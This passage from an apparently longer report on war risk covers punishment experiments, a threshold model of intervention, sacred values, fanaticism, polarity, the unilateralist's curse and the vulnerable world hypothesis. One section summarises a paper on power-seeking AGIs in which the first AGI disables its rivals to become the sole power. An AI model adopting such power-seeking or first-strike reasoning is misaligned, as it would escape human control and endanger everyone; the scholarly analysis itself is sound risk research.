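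A few people who punish selfishness can change how everyone behaves. In their review *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher explain that most people contribute if they expect others to. A small selfish minority can disappoint them until nobody contributes, unless selfish people are punished. In theory, even a minority willing to punish can make a selfish majority contribute.

In that game the punishers had lost money to the cheat. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, tested whether people would also punish on behalf of strangers. One player had 100 points and could give up to half of them to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend them to reduce the first player's total, by three points for each one spent. About 60 per cent of these observers punished gifts of less than half. If the first player gave nothing,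 observers spent 14 points on average, which would have taken 42 from him. That would have left him with 58, slightly more than the 50 he would have kept by giving half.

In a further experiment, victims punished more harshly than outsiders, taking away about 14 points for every ten that a player withheld from them, while outsiders took away about six. Whether outsiders punished a player also depended on what the other player did. When two players could each hand money to the other, 46 per cent of outsiders punished someone who kept his money while his partner handed it over, but only 21 per cent punished when both players kept it.

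Fehr and Fischbacher point out that breaking many rules hurts nobody in particular. If one citizen fails to vote, for example, no other citizen has much reason to retaliate. When people who weren't harmed punish violations anyway, a society can enforce many more rules, but these can include rules about what people may eat, whom they may marry and how they must pray.

### Punishing the generous and hitting back

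Punishment helps only if it falls on people who fail to cooperate. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the pool game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The cities differed only slightly in how players punished people who contributed less than they did, but enormously in how players punished people who contributed as much or more. Punishment of this second group was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens, and in some cities it was as harsh as the punishment of low contributors.

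With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of players' money in the least cooperative city to 90 per cent in the most cooperative. Contributions were lower in cities where students often punished generous players, and in some of these cities the chance to punish did not increase cooperation. Revenge was part of the reason, as players punished in one round were more likely to punish generous players in the next. They never learned who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the people who had contributed most.

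Punishment of the generous was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. This is worrying because great powers have no courts or police above them, although findings from students in 16 cities may not apply to governments.

The game also protected punishers, because their victims could not single them out. In the working paper *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) let victims punish their punishers in return. When groups changed every round, players used only 136 of 1,080 opportunities to punish, and victims retaliated against a quarter of these punishments. More than two-thirds of the retaliation was at least as severe as the original punishment. By the last round, players contributed an average of 3.1 of their 20 units, compared with 1.8 when nobody could punish and about 9 in a separate session where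 victims could not retaliate. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), concludes that cooperation broke down because cooperators became less willing to punish, and that groups ended up poorer than if punishment had been impossible.

Outsiders who punish others also risk revenge. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis, 2014) found that many people avenge punishment by a third party, and that fear of this makes third parties much less willing to punish. But a state could also make an enemy by staying out of a quarrel. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which people also punished those who had failed to punish cheats.

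The players in these experiments couldn't talk to each other, but governments can. Andrighetto and colleagues put 192 students in Valencia into groups that stayed together for 30 rounds, and gave each player a fixed number so that the others could track what they had done. In some groups, players who punished could also say how much people ought to contribute and why. In others, players who retaliated had to write a message to their target. Both arrangements raised contributions and earnings, and the possibility of retaliation did not seem to reduce cooperation in these groups. States also know who did what and interact repeatedly, so Nikiforakis's results may be too pessimistic a model for them. But explaining a rule helps most when the other side can be persuaded to accept it.

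### When each side thinks it is enforcing the rules

People who all want to cooperate can still disagree about what cooperation requires. Suppose that each unit in the pool pays 0.5 units to each of two lucky members and 0.3 to each of the other two. If everyone contributes 20, the lucky pair receive 40 each and the unlucky pair 24 each. The lucky pair may think it fair that everyone contributes the same, while the unlucky pair may think that those who gain more should contribute more. If the unlucky pair then contribute less, they will think they are being fair, but the lucky pair will think they are cheating, and both pairs will regard any punishment they inflict as deserved.

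In *Normative Conflict & Feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening tested groups that had several plausible norms. Punishment in these groups was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud than in groups without conflicting norms. The abstract of the published version, *Normative conflict and feuds* (2012), adds that the possibility of a feud kept people cooperating, but the feuds used up everything the groups gained from cooperating. Winter, Rauhut and Helbing reach a similar conclusion in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict* (2012), using a mathematical model in which dealings fail even though the individuals have cooperative motives.

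Groups may also judge character by different behaviour. *Culture Clash*, by Fouka and Schläpfer, contrasts a culture of honour, where people earn a good reputation by punishing wrongs, with one where they earn it by cooperating. Either system can sustain cooperation within a group. When the groups meet, however, someone who punishes an insult to protect his reputation may seem aggressive to the other group, and he may think its members weak if they let insults pass.

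It is easy to exaggerate such clashes. *Cooperation and Conflict* argues that when no authority enforces agreements between dissimilar groups, they fight far less often, and deal with each other peacefully far more often, than scholars have claimed. Most people who disapprove of their neighbours' customs do nothing about it, partly because the effort and risk would be too great.

### The threshold for intervention

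Suppose B keeps up a practice A detests, such as a form of worship. A loses m as long as the practice continues. A could fight to end the practice, with a probability p of success and a loss of a from the fighting. B will neither stop nor pay A to put up with it.

If A tolerates the practice, it loses m. If it fights, it loses a for certain, and it also loses m if it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. Fighting is therefore better for A when pm is greater than a. With m at 0.3 and p at 0.6, pm is 0.18, so A tolerates the practice if a is 0.25 but attacks if a is 0.10. A smaller loss from war is enough to make A attack, even if A hates the practice no more than before and B has done nothing new.

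Cheaper force also widens the range of things worth fighting over:

| Cost of war to A | Smallest m that leads A to attack, with p at 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

A will fight over something that merely annoys it when fighting requires the least sacrifice, but only over something it finds almost unbearable when fighting requires the most. Fehr and Fischbacher report that people in experiments also make fewer sacrifices for others' benefit when each sacrifice is larger. Much apparent tolerance may be reluctance to make the sacrifices that fighting requires, and technology that fights for its owner would remove that reluctance without making him any more tolerant.

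This result depends on B refusing to pay. If war would cost A 0.10, a payment of 0.08 would be enough to stop it from attacking. Suppose the practice is worth 0.2 to B and a war would cost B 0.1. B then expects to lose (0.6 × 0.2) + 0.1 = 0.22 by fighting, so it would do much better to pay. The two sides therefore have a bargaining range, unless one of them thinks the matter should not be for sale. Many Muslim rulers made such bargains for centuries, letting Christians and Jews keep their religion in return for a special tax.

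### Sacred values

A *sacred value* is something a person refuses to trade for money or any other ordinary good. Most parents would refuse to sell their child at any price, and would think less of anyone who asked for a price. People can feel the same way about a shrine, a border or a nation's right to exist.

In a 2007 study, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and colleagues presented Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students with possible peace deals in which the participant's own side gave up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added a material benefit, and in others the enemy also gave up something it held sacred. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the enemy's concession reduced them. For people who cared about the issue but did not regard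 it as sacred, material benefits made the deal easier to accept.

An offer of money can therefore make war more likely. Suppose B offers A 0.1 to put up with B's practice, which is more than the 0.08 A needed. If A sees the offer as a bribe and its dislike of the practice rises from 0.3 to 0.5, it would now need (0.6 × 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.2 to hold back. B may conclude that A is greedy and offer more, which would make things worse. An adviser who treats every refusal as a demand for a higher price would recommend that larger offer.

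The participants were judging imaginary deals, and people facing a real deal might be more flexible. They also have a reason to bluff, since a government may call a border sacred only to keep it. Symbolic concessions help either way, because they can satisfy a sincere believer and, if the claim was a bluff, they mean giving up less than land. But each side may have to give up a claim that its own believers hold sacred.

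Some believers would not accept even that. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics often see any compromise as betrayal, overrate their chances of victory and may welcome war. It also describes their preferences as "fussy", meaning that they consider almost every way of arranging the world immoral. In terms of the threshold, a fussy actor has a high m for nearly everything its neighbours do.

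### Regimes and religions imposed by force

States have often used force to impose or protect a form of government in another country. In a history published in 2010, the political scientist John Owen counted more than 200 cases since 1510. That averages about two every five years, but the cases came in waves. Catholics and Protestants fought over the established religion from the 1520s to the late seventeenth century. Monarchists and republicans fought from the 1770s to the mid-nineteenth century, and communists, fascists and liberal democrats for most of the twentieth.

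Fear, as well as zeal, drives some of these interventions. In Owen's account, a revolution or a great war in one country splits the elites of its neighbours along the same ideological lines. A king who sees a republic next door may fear for his own throne and worry that the republic will side with his enemies. His m then includes fear as well as disapproval, and he may attack a regime whose principles hardly interest him. When fear is part of the motive, preaching tolerance is less likely to prevent war and reassurance is more likely to.

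The Thirty Years' War involved both factors. It began in 1618, when Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Catholic Habsburg rulers. By 1629 the Habsburg emperor, Ferdinand II, was winning, and he ordered Protestants to hand back church lands they had taken since 1552. He had wanted those lands before, but now it looked easy to take them by force. The order alarmed even Protestant princes who had stayed loyal to him, and some of them later joined the Swedish invasion. Catholic France paid for the Swedish army and then entered the war itself, because its leaders feared the Habsburgs more than they disliked Protestantism. By one common estimate, about five million people died, mostly from disease and hunger.

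In the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, Catholics and Protestants who would never have renounced their sacred claims agreed to stop enforcing them. In most of the Holy Roman Empire, each church could keep the property and public worship it had on 1 January 1624. A prince who changed his religion could no longer force his subjects to follow him. In the empire's assembly, Catholics and Protestants had to settle religious questions by agreement, so neither could outvote the other. Pope Innocent X declared the religious terms void, but Catholic princes kept to them anyway.

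The terms covered Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists but not smaller sects, and they left the Habsburgs with nearly full control over religion in most of their own lands. Both sides had needed thirty years of war to learn that neither could win. In the model, their estimates of p had fallen and the losses they expected from fighting had risen, until pm was below a. If one side had found a way to win with few losses in 1650, the clauses on worship might not have protected the other for long. Wars between people with powerful technology could do irreparable damage long before the two sides learned that neither could win.

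### Fanaticism and mass killing

When rulers leave each other alone, they avoid wars with one another, but nobody protects their subjects from them. Althaus and his colleagues looked at deliberate mass killing since 1800, including wars, and found 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst accounted for 181 million of the 266 million deaths. The researchers judge that fanatical ideology was among the few most important causes of eight of those ten. The eight include the Taiping Rebellion in China, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war that killed over twenty million people, and the regimes of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Of the other two, the researchers attribute the First World War mainly to competition between states and King Leopold's rule in the Congo mainly to greed.

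They define *fanaticism* as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Fanatical actors were responsible for 69 per cent of the deaths and clearly non-fanatical ones for 16 per cent. In their breakdown by type of government, totalitarian regimes accounted for 60 per cent of the deaths, other authoritarian regimes for 30 per cent and democracies for less than 3 per cent.

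These figures depend on many judgements, as the researchers admit. They split the Second World War into three events and left out famines they considered accidental. They also excluded the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed over 15 million people, because most of the deaths came before 1800. They are still confident that fanaticism contributed to most of the deaths. But they classified the cases themselves, and someone who already knows that a regime killed millions will find it easy to call its beliefs fanatical. The list also leaves out fanatical movements that killed few people, so it can't show how often such beliefs lead to slaughter. Stalin and Mao mainly killed people they already ruled, so their cases are better evidence about unchecked power than about wars between rivals.

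People use the word "fanatic" to attack their opponents. Katsafanas, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, traces its use to the sixteenth century, when Martin Luther applied it to religious rebels and urged people to "smite, slay and stab" them. About 100,000 peasants died in the German Peasants' War of 1524–25, most of them killed by the princes' armies. In the nineteenth century, people called both the opponents of slavery and its defenders fanatics. The abolitionists shared some of the features that Katsafanas finds in fanatics, such as unwavering commitment and certainty, but they were right. People who regard a rival as a fanatic also have an excuse not to negotiate, so wrongly judging a rival to be one can itself cause a war.

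Critics of the essay object that liberal powers have imposed their own order violently while describing it as freedom and reason. Western governments encouraged the anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people, and supported them with intelligence. Defenders of the essay answer that fanatical anti-communism drove this support, and that liberal governments had to hide it because it broke their own rules. But communists can say much the same about Stalin, and any creed will look innocent if its followers disown all the crimes committed in its name. The better defence is that courts, elections and a free press let liberal countries discover and correct such crimes, although these institutions protect the countries' own citizens best. The low figure for democracies may also understate their responsibility, if a massacre that a democracy encouraged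 counts only against the government that carried it out.

### Stopping atrocities by force

If rulers do their worst killing at home, a rule against interference protects them. In 1994, extremists in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, while the United Nations withdrew most of its peacekeepers. Foreign governments may have stayed below the threshold for intervening because, although they minded the killing, their m was small since the victims were strangers, and the risk to their own soldiers outweighed it. Making force less risky to use would make rescues easier as well as crusades, and a government that could have sent machines instead of soldiers might have intervened.

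Some interventions have worked. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, who had caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million people in under four years. Vietnam acted largely because the Khmer Rouge had been raiding its border villages, but the invasion still stopped the mass killing. China, an ally of the Khmer Rouge, then invaded northern Vietnam to punish it, and tens of thousands of people died. An outsider who punishes an offender can expect retaliation from the offender's allies too.

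Interventions also fail because leaders confuse winning a battle with achieving what they fought for. American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, and years of civil war followed. Suppose A has a 0.95 chance of defeating B's army but only a 0.3 chance of ending the practice for good. With m at 0.3 and a at 0.10, a leader who uses the first probability gets 0.285, which is more than a, and attacks. The second probability is the right one to use, and it gives 0.09, which is less than a and so a reason not to attack. Better weapons raise the chance of defeating the army but may do little to raise the chance of changing how people live afterwards. A leader who says he is fighting for B's people should also include their deaths in a, although the simple threshold leaves them out.

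The case for force is therefore at its strongest only when mass killing is already under way, a war is unlikely to kill as many people, and stopping the killing does not require remaking the country. Even then, somebody has to judge the facts, and anyone who wants a war has a reason to claim that an atrocity is happening. In February 2022, Vladimir Putin told Russian television viewers that he was sending troops into Ukraine to protect people from genocide, but he offered no good evidence for this.

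## How the number of powers affects the risk

Five governments and a few private groups had powerful AI when the quarrel over the valley began. If only two governments had had it, a war could have started in fewer ways, but no strong third party could have mediated or made an attacker hesitate. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether a world with two major powers is safer than one with several.

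### Two great powers or many

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, thought two great powers were safer than several. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) summarises his argument that each superpower in the Cold War could deter the other and was strong enough to restrain its own allies. The United States restrained Britain and France in 1956, when they seized the Suez Canal. Waltz also argued that governments miscalculate more when they have more powers to watch.

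Mearsheimer (1990), in *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War*, adds that having more great powers creates more pairs that can go to war. Two powers form one pair, three form three, five form ten and nine form thirty-six. When there are several powers, two can also gang up on a third country, as Germany and the Soviet Union did on Poland in 1939. Countries also can't be sure who will join which side. Before 1914, Germany did not know whether Britain would fight and did not foresee that the United States eventually would.

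Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew. With many powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, and neutral countries can mediate, whereas with only two, every dispute sets the same enemies against each other. Governments also have limited attention. A government that divided its attention equally among its rivals would give its only rival all of it in a world of two powers, but would give each rival only an eighth in a world of nine. Deutsch and Singer argued that a government needs to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards war, so having many rivals would keep most quarrels below that level.

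Governments do not divide their attention equally, however, and an obsession with one rival is enough to start a war. Powerful AI would also weaken the argument from divided attention, since a government with millions of machine analysts could watch every rival closely. Deutsch and Singer set aside the effects of radical changes in weapons, which are the main worry here. Their model also implied that a world of many powers eventually destroys itself. They cite the Italian city states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They still thought a world of two hostile blocs was much less stable.

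Both sides are partly right about third parties. Suppose A would beat B with probability 0.8 if they fought alone, but only 0.3 if C helped B, and that A would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. If A expects C to stay out, war is worth 0.7 of the prize to it. If A thinks C is as likely as not to join, war is worth only 0.45, so A would accept an offer of half the prize instead of fighting. C therefore prevents the war only if A thinks C is likely enough to help B. In most of the largest wars Lebow studied, the initiators had misjudged who would come to their victim's aid.

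Others think the world is safest when one country dominates. The United States had no equal for about twenty-five years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and no great powers fought each other in that time. This peace was partly a matter of definition, because a single great power has no equal to fight. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a review of the dispute by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites Nuno Monteiro's reply that dominance encourages wars against smaller states that defy the dominant power. American dominance also did not prevent the genocide in Rwanda, and a ruler without rivals creates other dangers.

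### What the record can settle

Mearsheimer returned to the subject in a 2026 article. According to India's World's summary, *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, he counts nine great-power wars from 1800 to 1945, when there were several great powers, and no direct war between the two superpowers afterwards. At the earlier rate, the chance of no such war in the forty-six years from 1945 to 1991 would have been only 5 or 6 per cent. At the rate of two a century that 80,000 Hours gives, it would have been about 40 per cent. So whether the long peace needs a special explanation depends on which wars one counts.

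If the long peace after 1945 does need an explanation, nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate, but they arrived at the same time as the two superpowers. Mearsheimer credits both, along with the rough military equality of the two sides. Waltz later wrote that nuclear weapons would give a world of many powers much of the simplicity of a world of two. Earlier history has few cases with only two great powers, and some of them count against Waltz's view that two are safer than several. Athens and Sparta fought, as did Rome and Carthage. Mearsheimer admitted in 1990 that no study had settled the question and that he was relying mainly on deduction.

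Wayman tried to settle the question with data on the great powers from 1815 to 1965. He separated how evenly the powers shared military and economic strength from how tightly they clustered into alliances, two things earlier writers had often confused. He classed power as spread out whenever the two strongest held no more than half of the great powers' total. Power was spread out 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the wars involving great powers began in those years. Wars were slightly rarer when power was spread out, but three-quarters of the wars that began then were large, compared with a quarter when two powers predominated. These figures imply that large wars began about twice as often per year when power was spread out.

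That result would be worrying for anyone concerned about catastrophe, but it depends heavily on the two world wars, because power was most evenly spread around 1900 and just before the Second World War. The Stimson Center instead concludes from the research that a world of many powers has more wars, but that most are civil wars or small conflicts.

Wayman's results on alliances support Deutsch and Singer only for the twentieth century, when wars tended to follow a tightening of the blocs. In the nineteenth century the opposite happened. The results also depend on the measure. Wayman's measure shows alliances more tightly clustered in the 1950s than at any time since Napoleon, while another scholar's index puts the 1950s among the four decades with the most scattered alliances. That index gives a grouping of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO. The Stimson Center found three studies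 that put 1919 in three different categories, and it quotes Joseph Grieco's view that there is little reason to think the number of powers affects the chance of war at all.

Another test is Mearsheimer's own forecast in 1990 that Europe's next forty-five years would be substantially more violent than the last forty-five, in which he counted only about 15,000 Europeans killed in wars. Russia's war in Ukraine killed more than six times as many people in 2025 alone. The Stimson Center nevertheless considers the forecast a failure, because Europe did not return to a struggle of all against all. Even if it had succeeded, it would be weak evidence about how the number of powers affects the risk, since Mearsheimer now attributes the war in Ukraine to what the United States did while it was the only great power.

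### The arithmetic of many actors

All these studies concern a handful of states, but AI might give far more actors the means to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each actor has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one in any year, whatever the others do. With nine actors, the chance that none does so in a given year is 0.999⁹, or about 99.1 per cent, so the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 0.9 per cent.

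| Actors | Chance in one year | In ten years | In fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 9% | 36% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The table shows why people who tolerate about nine nuclear-armed states might fear a thousand groups with similarly powerful weapons. But the figures assume that all the actors are equally dangerous and independent of one another.

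The risk depends on who gains the power as well as on how many do, because some actors are more dangerous than others. A cult with a 10 per cent yearly chance of starting a catastrophe would add slightly more risk than a hundred governments that each had a 0.1 per cent chance.

Deterrence makes each actor's choice depend on the others. The only country to have used nuclear weapons in war did so when nobody else had them. In a world of nine armed powers, each has eight others to fear, so each may be less dangerous than it would be alone. But for a thousand actors to be as safe as nine, each would have to be about 110 times less likely to attack than each of the nine. Deterrence would probably not achieve that, partly because victims would find it harder to identify their attacker among a thousand suspects.

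Alliances reduce the number of separate decisions, because members restrain one another, but they also spread wars. Wayman argues that a great power can abandon a reckless ally only if it doesn't need that ally for its own defence. In 1914 Germany felt surrounded, and its only great-power ally in Europe was Austria-Hungary, so Germany promised support whatever Austria-Hungary did.

Powers may also copy each other. Suppose that after one of nine powers attacks, each of the other eight has a 10 per cent chance of copying it. The chance of a first attack is the same as before, but if one happens, there is a 57 per cent chance that a second follows.

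A shared cause, such as a false warning that everyone believes, can lead many actors to attack in the same year. If a thousand actors each had a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63 per cent. In the extreme case where they all attack or all hold back, that chance would fall to 0.1 per cent, but any year with an attack would have a thousand of them. Shared causes therefore make people safer if a single attack is enough to ruin everyone, and less safe if the world could survive one attack but not a hundred.

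### When the most mistaken actor decides

A large number of actors can be dangerous even if all of them want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but one disagrees and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. The most optimistic country therefore decides for everyone, and the more countries there are, the more mistaken the most optimistic one is likely to be. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

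In their model, each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth. If the true value is −1, an actor will wrongly go ahead only if it overestimates by more than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is much higher:

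| True value of the project | 1 actor | 4 actors | 9 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 79% | Almost 100% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 19% | Almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 74% |

If a thousand well-meaning actors can each start a project, it will probably go ahead even when almost all of them can see it is terrible. One actor's rash decision can also undo the caution of many others. Bostrom and colleagues report that in the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine then worked out the mechanism and published it, believing that nuclear secrecy did more harm than openness.

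The same problem arises when any one actor can block something good. If all nine powers have to ratify a treaty, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it takes effect.

Actors who understand the curse can largely escape it by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it more harshly. Bidders in auctions take a similar precaution, called *bid shading*. The highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. In one version of the model, four actors do best if they go ahead only when their estimates are above 1. For a project with a true value of −1, this reduces the chance of a mistake from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse does not afflict every kind of agent. But the remedy requires actors to have some idea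 of how many others could act and to respect their judgement, and a government that thinks its rivals are wicked will see no reason to defer to them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. People who defied the majority have often done much good. That is a fair reason to tolerate dissent about most things, but every past mistake was one that humanity survived. An Australian landowner who released a few rabbits in 1859 ruined large areas of farmland, but Australians could still farm elsewhere. They could not have recovered in the same way from an engineered plague.

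### Whether rivalry fades in a crowd

Each power may also care less about rank when there are more of them. In the earlier example, A refused a deal that would bring it 10 and B 12, because it cared about its own gain minus 0.9 times B's. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal showed that this concern about relative gains can block cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more.

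If A compares itself with the average of all the others, then with nine powers B's gain of 12 raises that average by only 1.5. A then values the deal at 10 − (0.9 × 1.5) = 8.65 and accepts. War also becomes less attractive, because two rivals who ruin each other both fall behind everyone else. When A and B each cared only about the gap between them, their bargaining range was zero. If each instead cares only about its lead over the average of the others, the range is 0.067 with three powers and 0.156 with nine, which is close to the 0.2 they would have if they didn't care about rank.

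Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realists' arguments. Snidal replied in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) argues that states compare percentage gains and that the number of states usually grows because one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. If so, concern about rank can still prevent cooperation under many conditions.

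How the number of powers affects the risk also depends on whom states compare themselves with. Renshon found that they mostly compare themselves with others in their own group. If A cares only about how it compares with B, adding seven more powers doesn't change that comparison, and the two may be as hostile as they would be alone.

### How many powers might have AGI

*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, discusses AGIs that seek power for themselves. Suppose one AGI in ten shares human values. If a single AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will defend human interests. Humanity might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The paper tentatively concludes that many powers would be safer than one, unless they remained at war for a long time.

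That argument is weaker when AGIs obey human owners. Some people would then be in charge however many powers there were, and the remaining danger would be the long wars that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat as an exception. But with several powers, a cruel owner would have to contend with the others. Herd doubts that several powers could coexist indefinitely, even if they emerged.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether several powers would emerge. The first AGI tries to disable its rivals before they can protect themselves. It succeeds if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the second AGI's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, the first AGI attacks long before the second is ready, and almost certainly only one power emerges. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a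 defence still takes 3, the second AGI is ready after 18 days and both almost certainly survive. How fast each AGI develops makes no difference in this model, because both need the same time. More competing projects would shorten the lag, making several powers more likely.

The two philosophers provisionally think attacks will probably take less time than either the lag or a defence, which would favour a single power. One of their worked examples gives at least a 92 per cent chance of that outcome, but the figure only illustrates the method. They also assume that the first AGI will attack as soon as it can, but an obedient one would wait for its owner's order, which might never come. In 2025, Nielsen expected several parties to build superintelligence unless one organisation came to dominate.

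Most forecasts about states also point to several powers. In October 2023 the Stimson Center judged that the world was entering a period in which the United States and China would lead and second-rank countries such as India, Japan and Germany would grow in importance. It noted that Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth disagreed and still saw the United States as partly dominant. In his 2026 article, as India's World reports, Mearsheimer expects the United States, China and Russia to remain the only great powers until 2076, with India as the one possible addition. He thinks China's ageing, shrinking population will keep it from overtaking the United States, which can attract immigrants. If machines came to do most of the work, population would be a much poorer guide to power, especially over fifty years.

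## How cheap means of destruction change the decision to fight

Making a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials, but Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a physicist in 1933 finding a way to make one from household materials. The physicist wants to keep it secret, but he can't persuade his colleagues to stop their research without telling them why. If the government banned nuclear physics, idle physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Before long, extortionists, fanatics and people with a grudge would be destroying cities.

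Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people first change how they govern themselves. At present, states cannot reliably cooperate when they think their security is at stake, or stop small groups from doing forbidden things in secret. And among billions of people, a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

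Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Which motives matter for which danger

A black ball could make destruction so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it. Bostrom expects some of them to act out of revenge or ideological hatred. People who only want to be ahead of others have less use for such a weapon, because they need those others to survive. Suppose that one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would use the weapon. If only one person in a million could make it, and ability were unrelated to motive, the chance that anybody had both would be less than one in a thousand. If one person in a thousand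 could make it, about one person would have both, and if everyone could, all 800 would. At present, people who have spent years learning dangerous skills often have careers and families to lose, which discourages them from causing such harm. An AI would remove that protection if it supplied the skills to people with less to lose.

The more harm a single attack can do, the harder it must be to carry out if civilisation is to survive. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. If the same effort could release a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably end within a few years, because one successful attack would be enough.

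Another kind of black ball would make it safe for a great power to strike first. Mutual assured destruction worked in the Cold War partly because neither superpower could find the other's submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived almost unharmed. Fear alone could then start a war, and rivalry would make war more likely, since each side would also gain rank by ruining the other. A government that wanted to impose its norms would have less to lose by fighting for them. A victim's desire for revenge normally helps to deter attacks, but it would not do so if the victim had nothing left to retaliate with.

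Bostrom also considers technologies that give a great many people reason to do a little harm each. His example is a much worse version of global warming, in which ordinary driving and farming together cause a disaster. Rivalry can make this worse, as when people buy larger cars to outdo their neighbours. Revenge could work in the same way if millions of people used AI for petty attacks on institutions they resented. For example, a hospital might be unable to function if enough people each made a few false bookings. The wish to enforce norms may help, because people who are willing to punish small offences even when they lose by doing so can keep those offences rare.

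His remaining category is accidental destruction, which requires no wish to fight, though rivalry can lead people to accept a known danger. Bostrom asks what the scientists who built the first atomic bomb would have done if they had calculated a 1 per cent chance that testing it would set fire to the atmosphere. They might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

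### Whether destruction is getting easier

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that he has not seen data showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, bombs, germs or computers. He also warns against reasoning about policy from very unlikely extremes, as legal experts warn against changing the law to fit extreme cases.

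*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. But these figures don't measure how many people each attacker could kill, so Hanson's objection largely stands.

However, the lack of a trend is weak evidence against a black ball. The power to destroy a city with one bomb arrived in a single step in 1945, and a chart of earlier explosions would not have predicted it. But this argument also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since it predicts neither a trend nor a date. The urn may also contain inventions that protect people. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends once people can afford an adequate defence, so the outcome depends heavily on whether defences arrive in time.

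### Attack, defence and rising investment

The *offence–defence balance* is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis suggested measuring it by how much a state has to spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, two frightened states can both make themselves safe. If it is more, each may feel safer striking first. Jervis also asked whether a state's neighbours can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With AI they often can't, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner either repair or exploit them.

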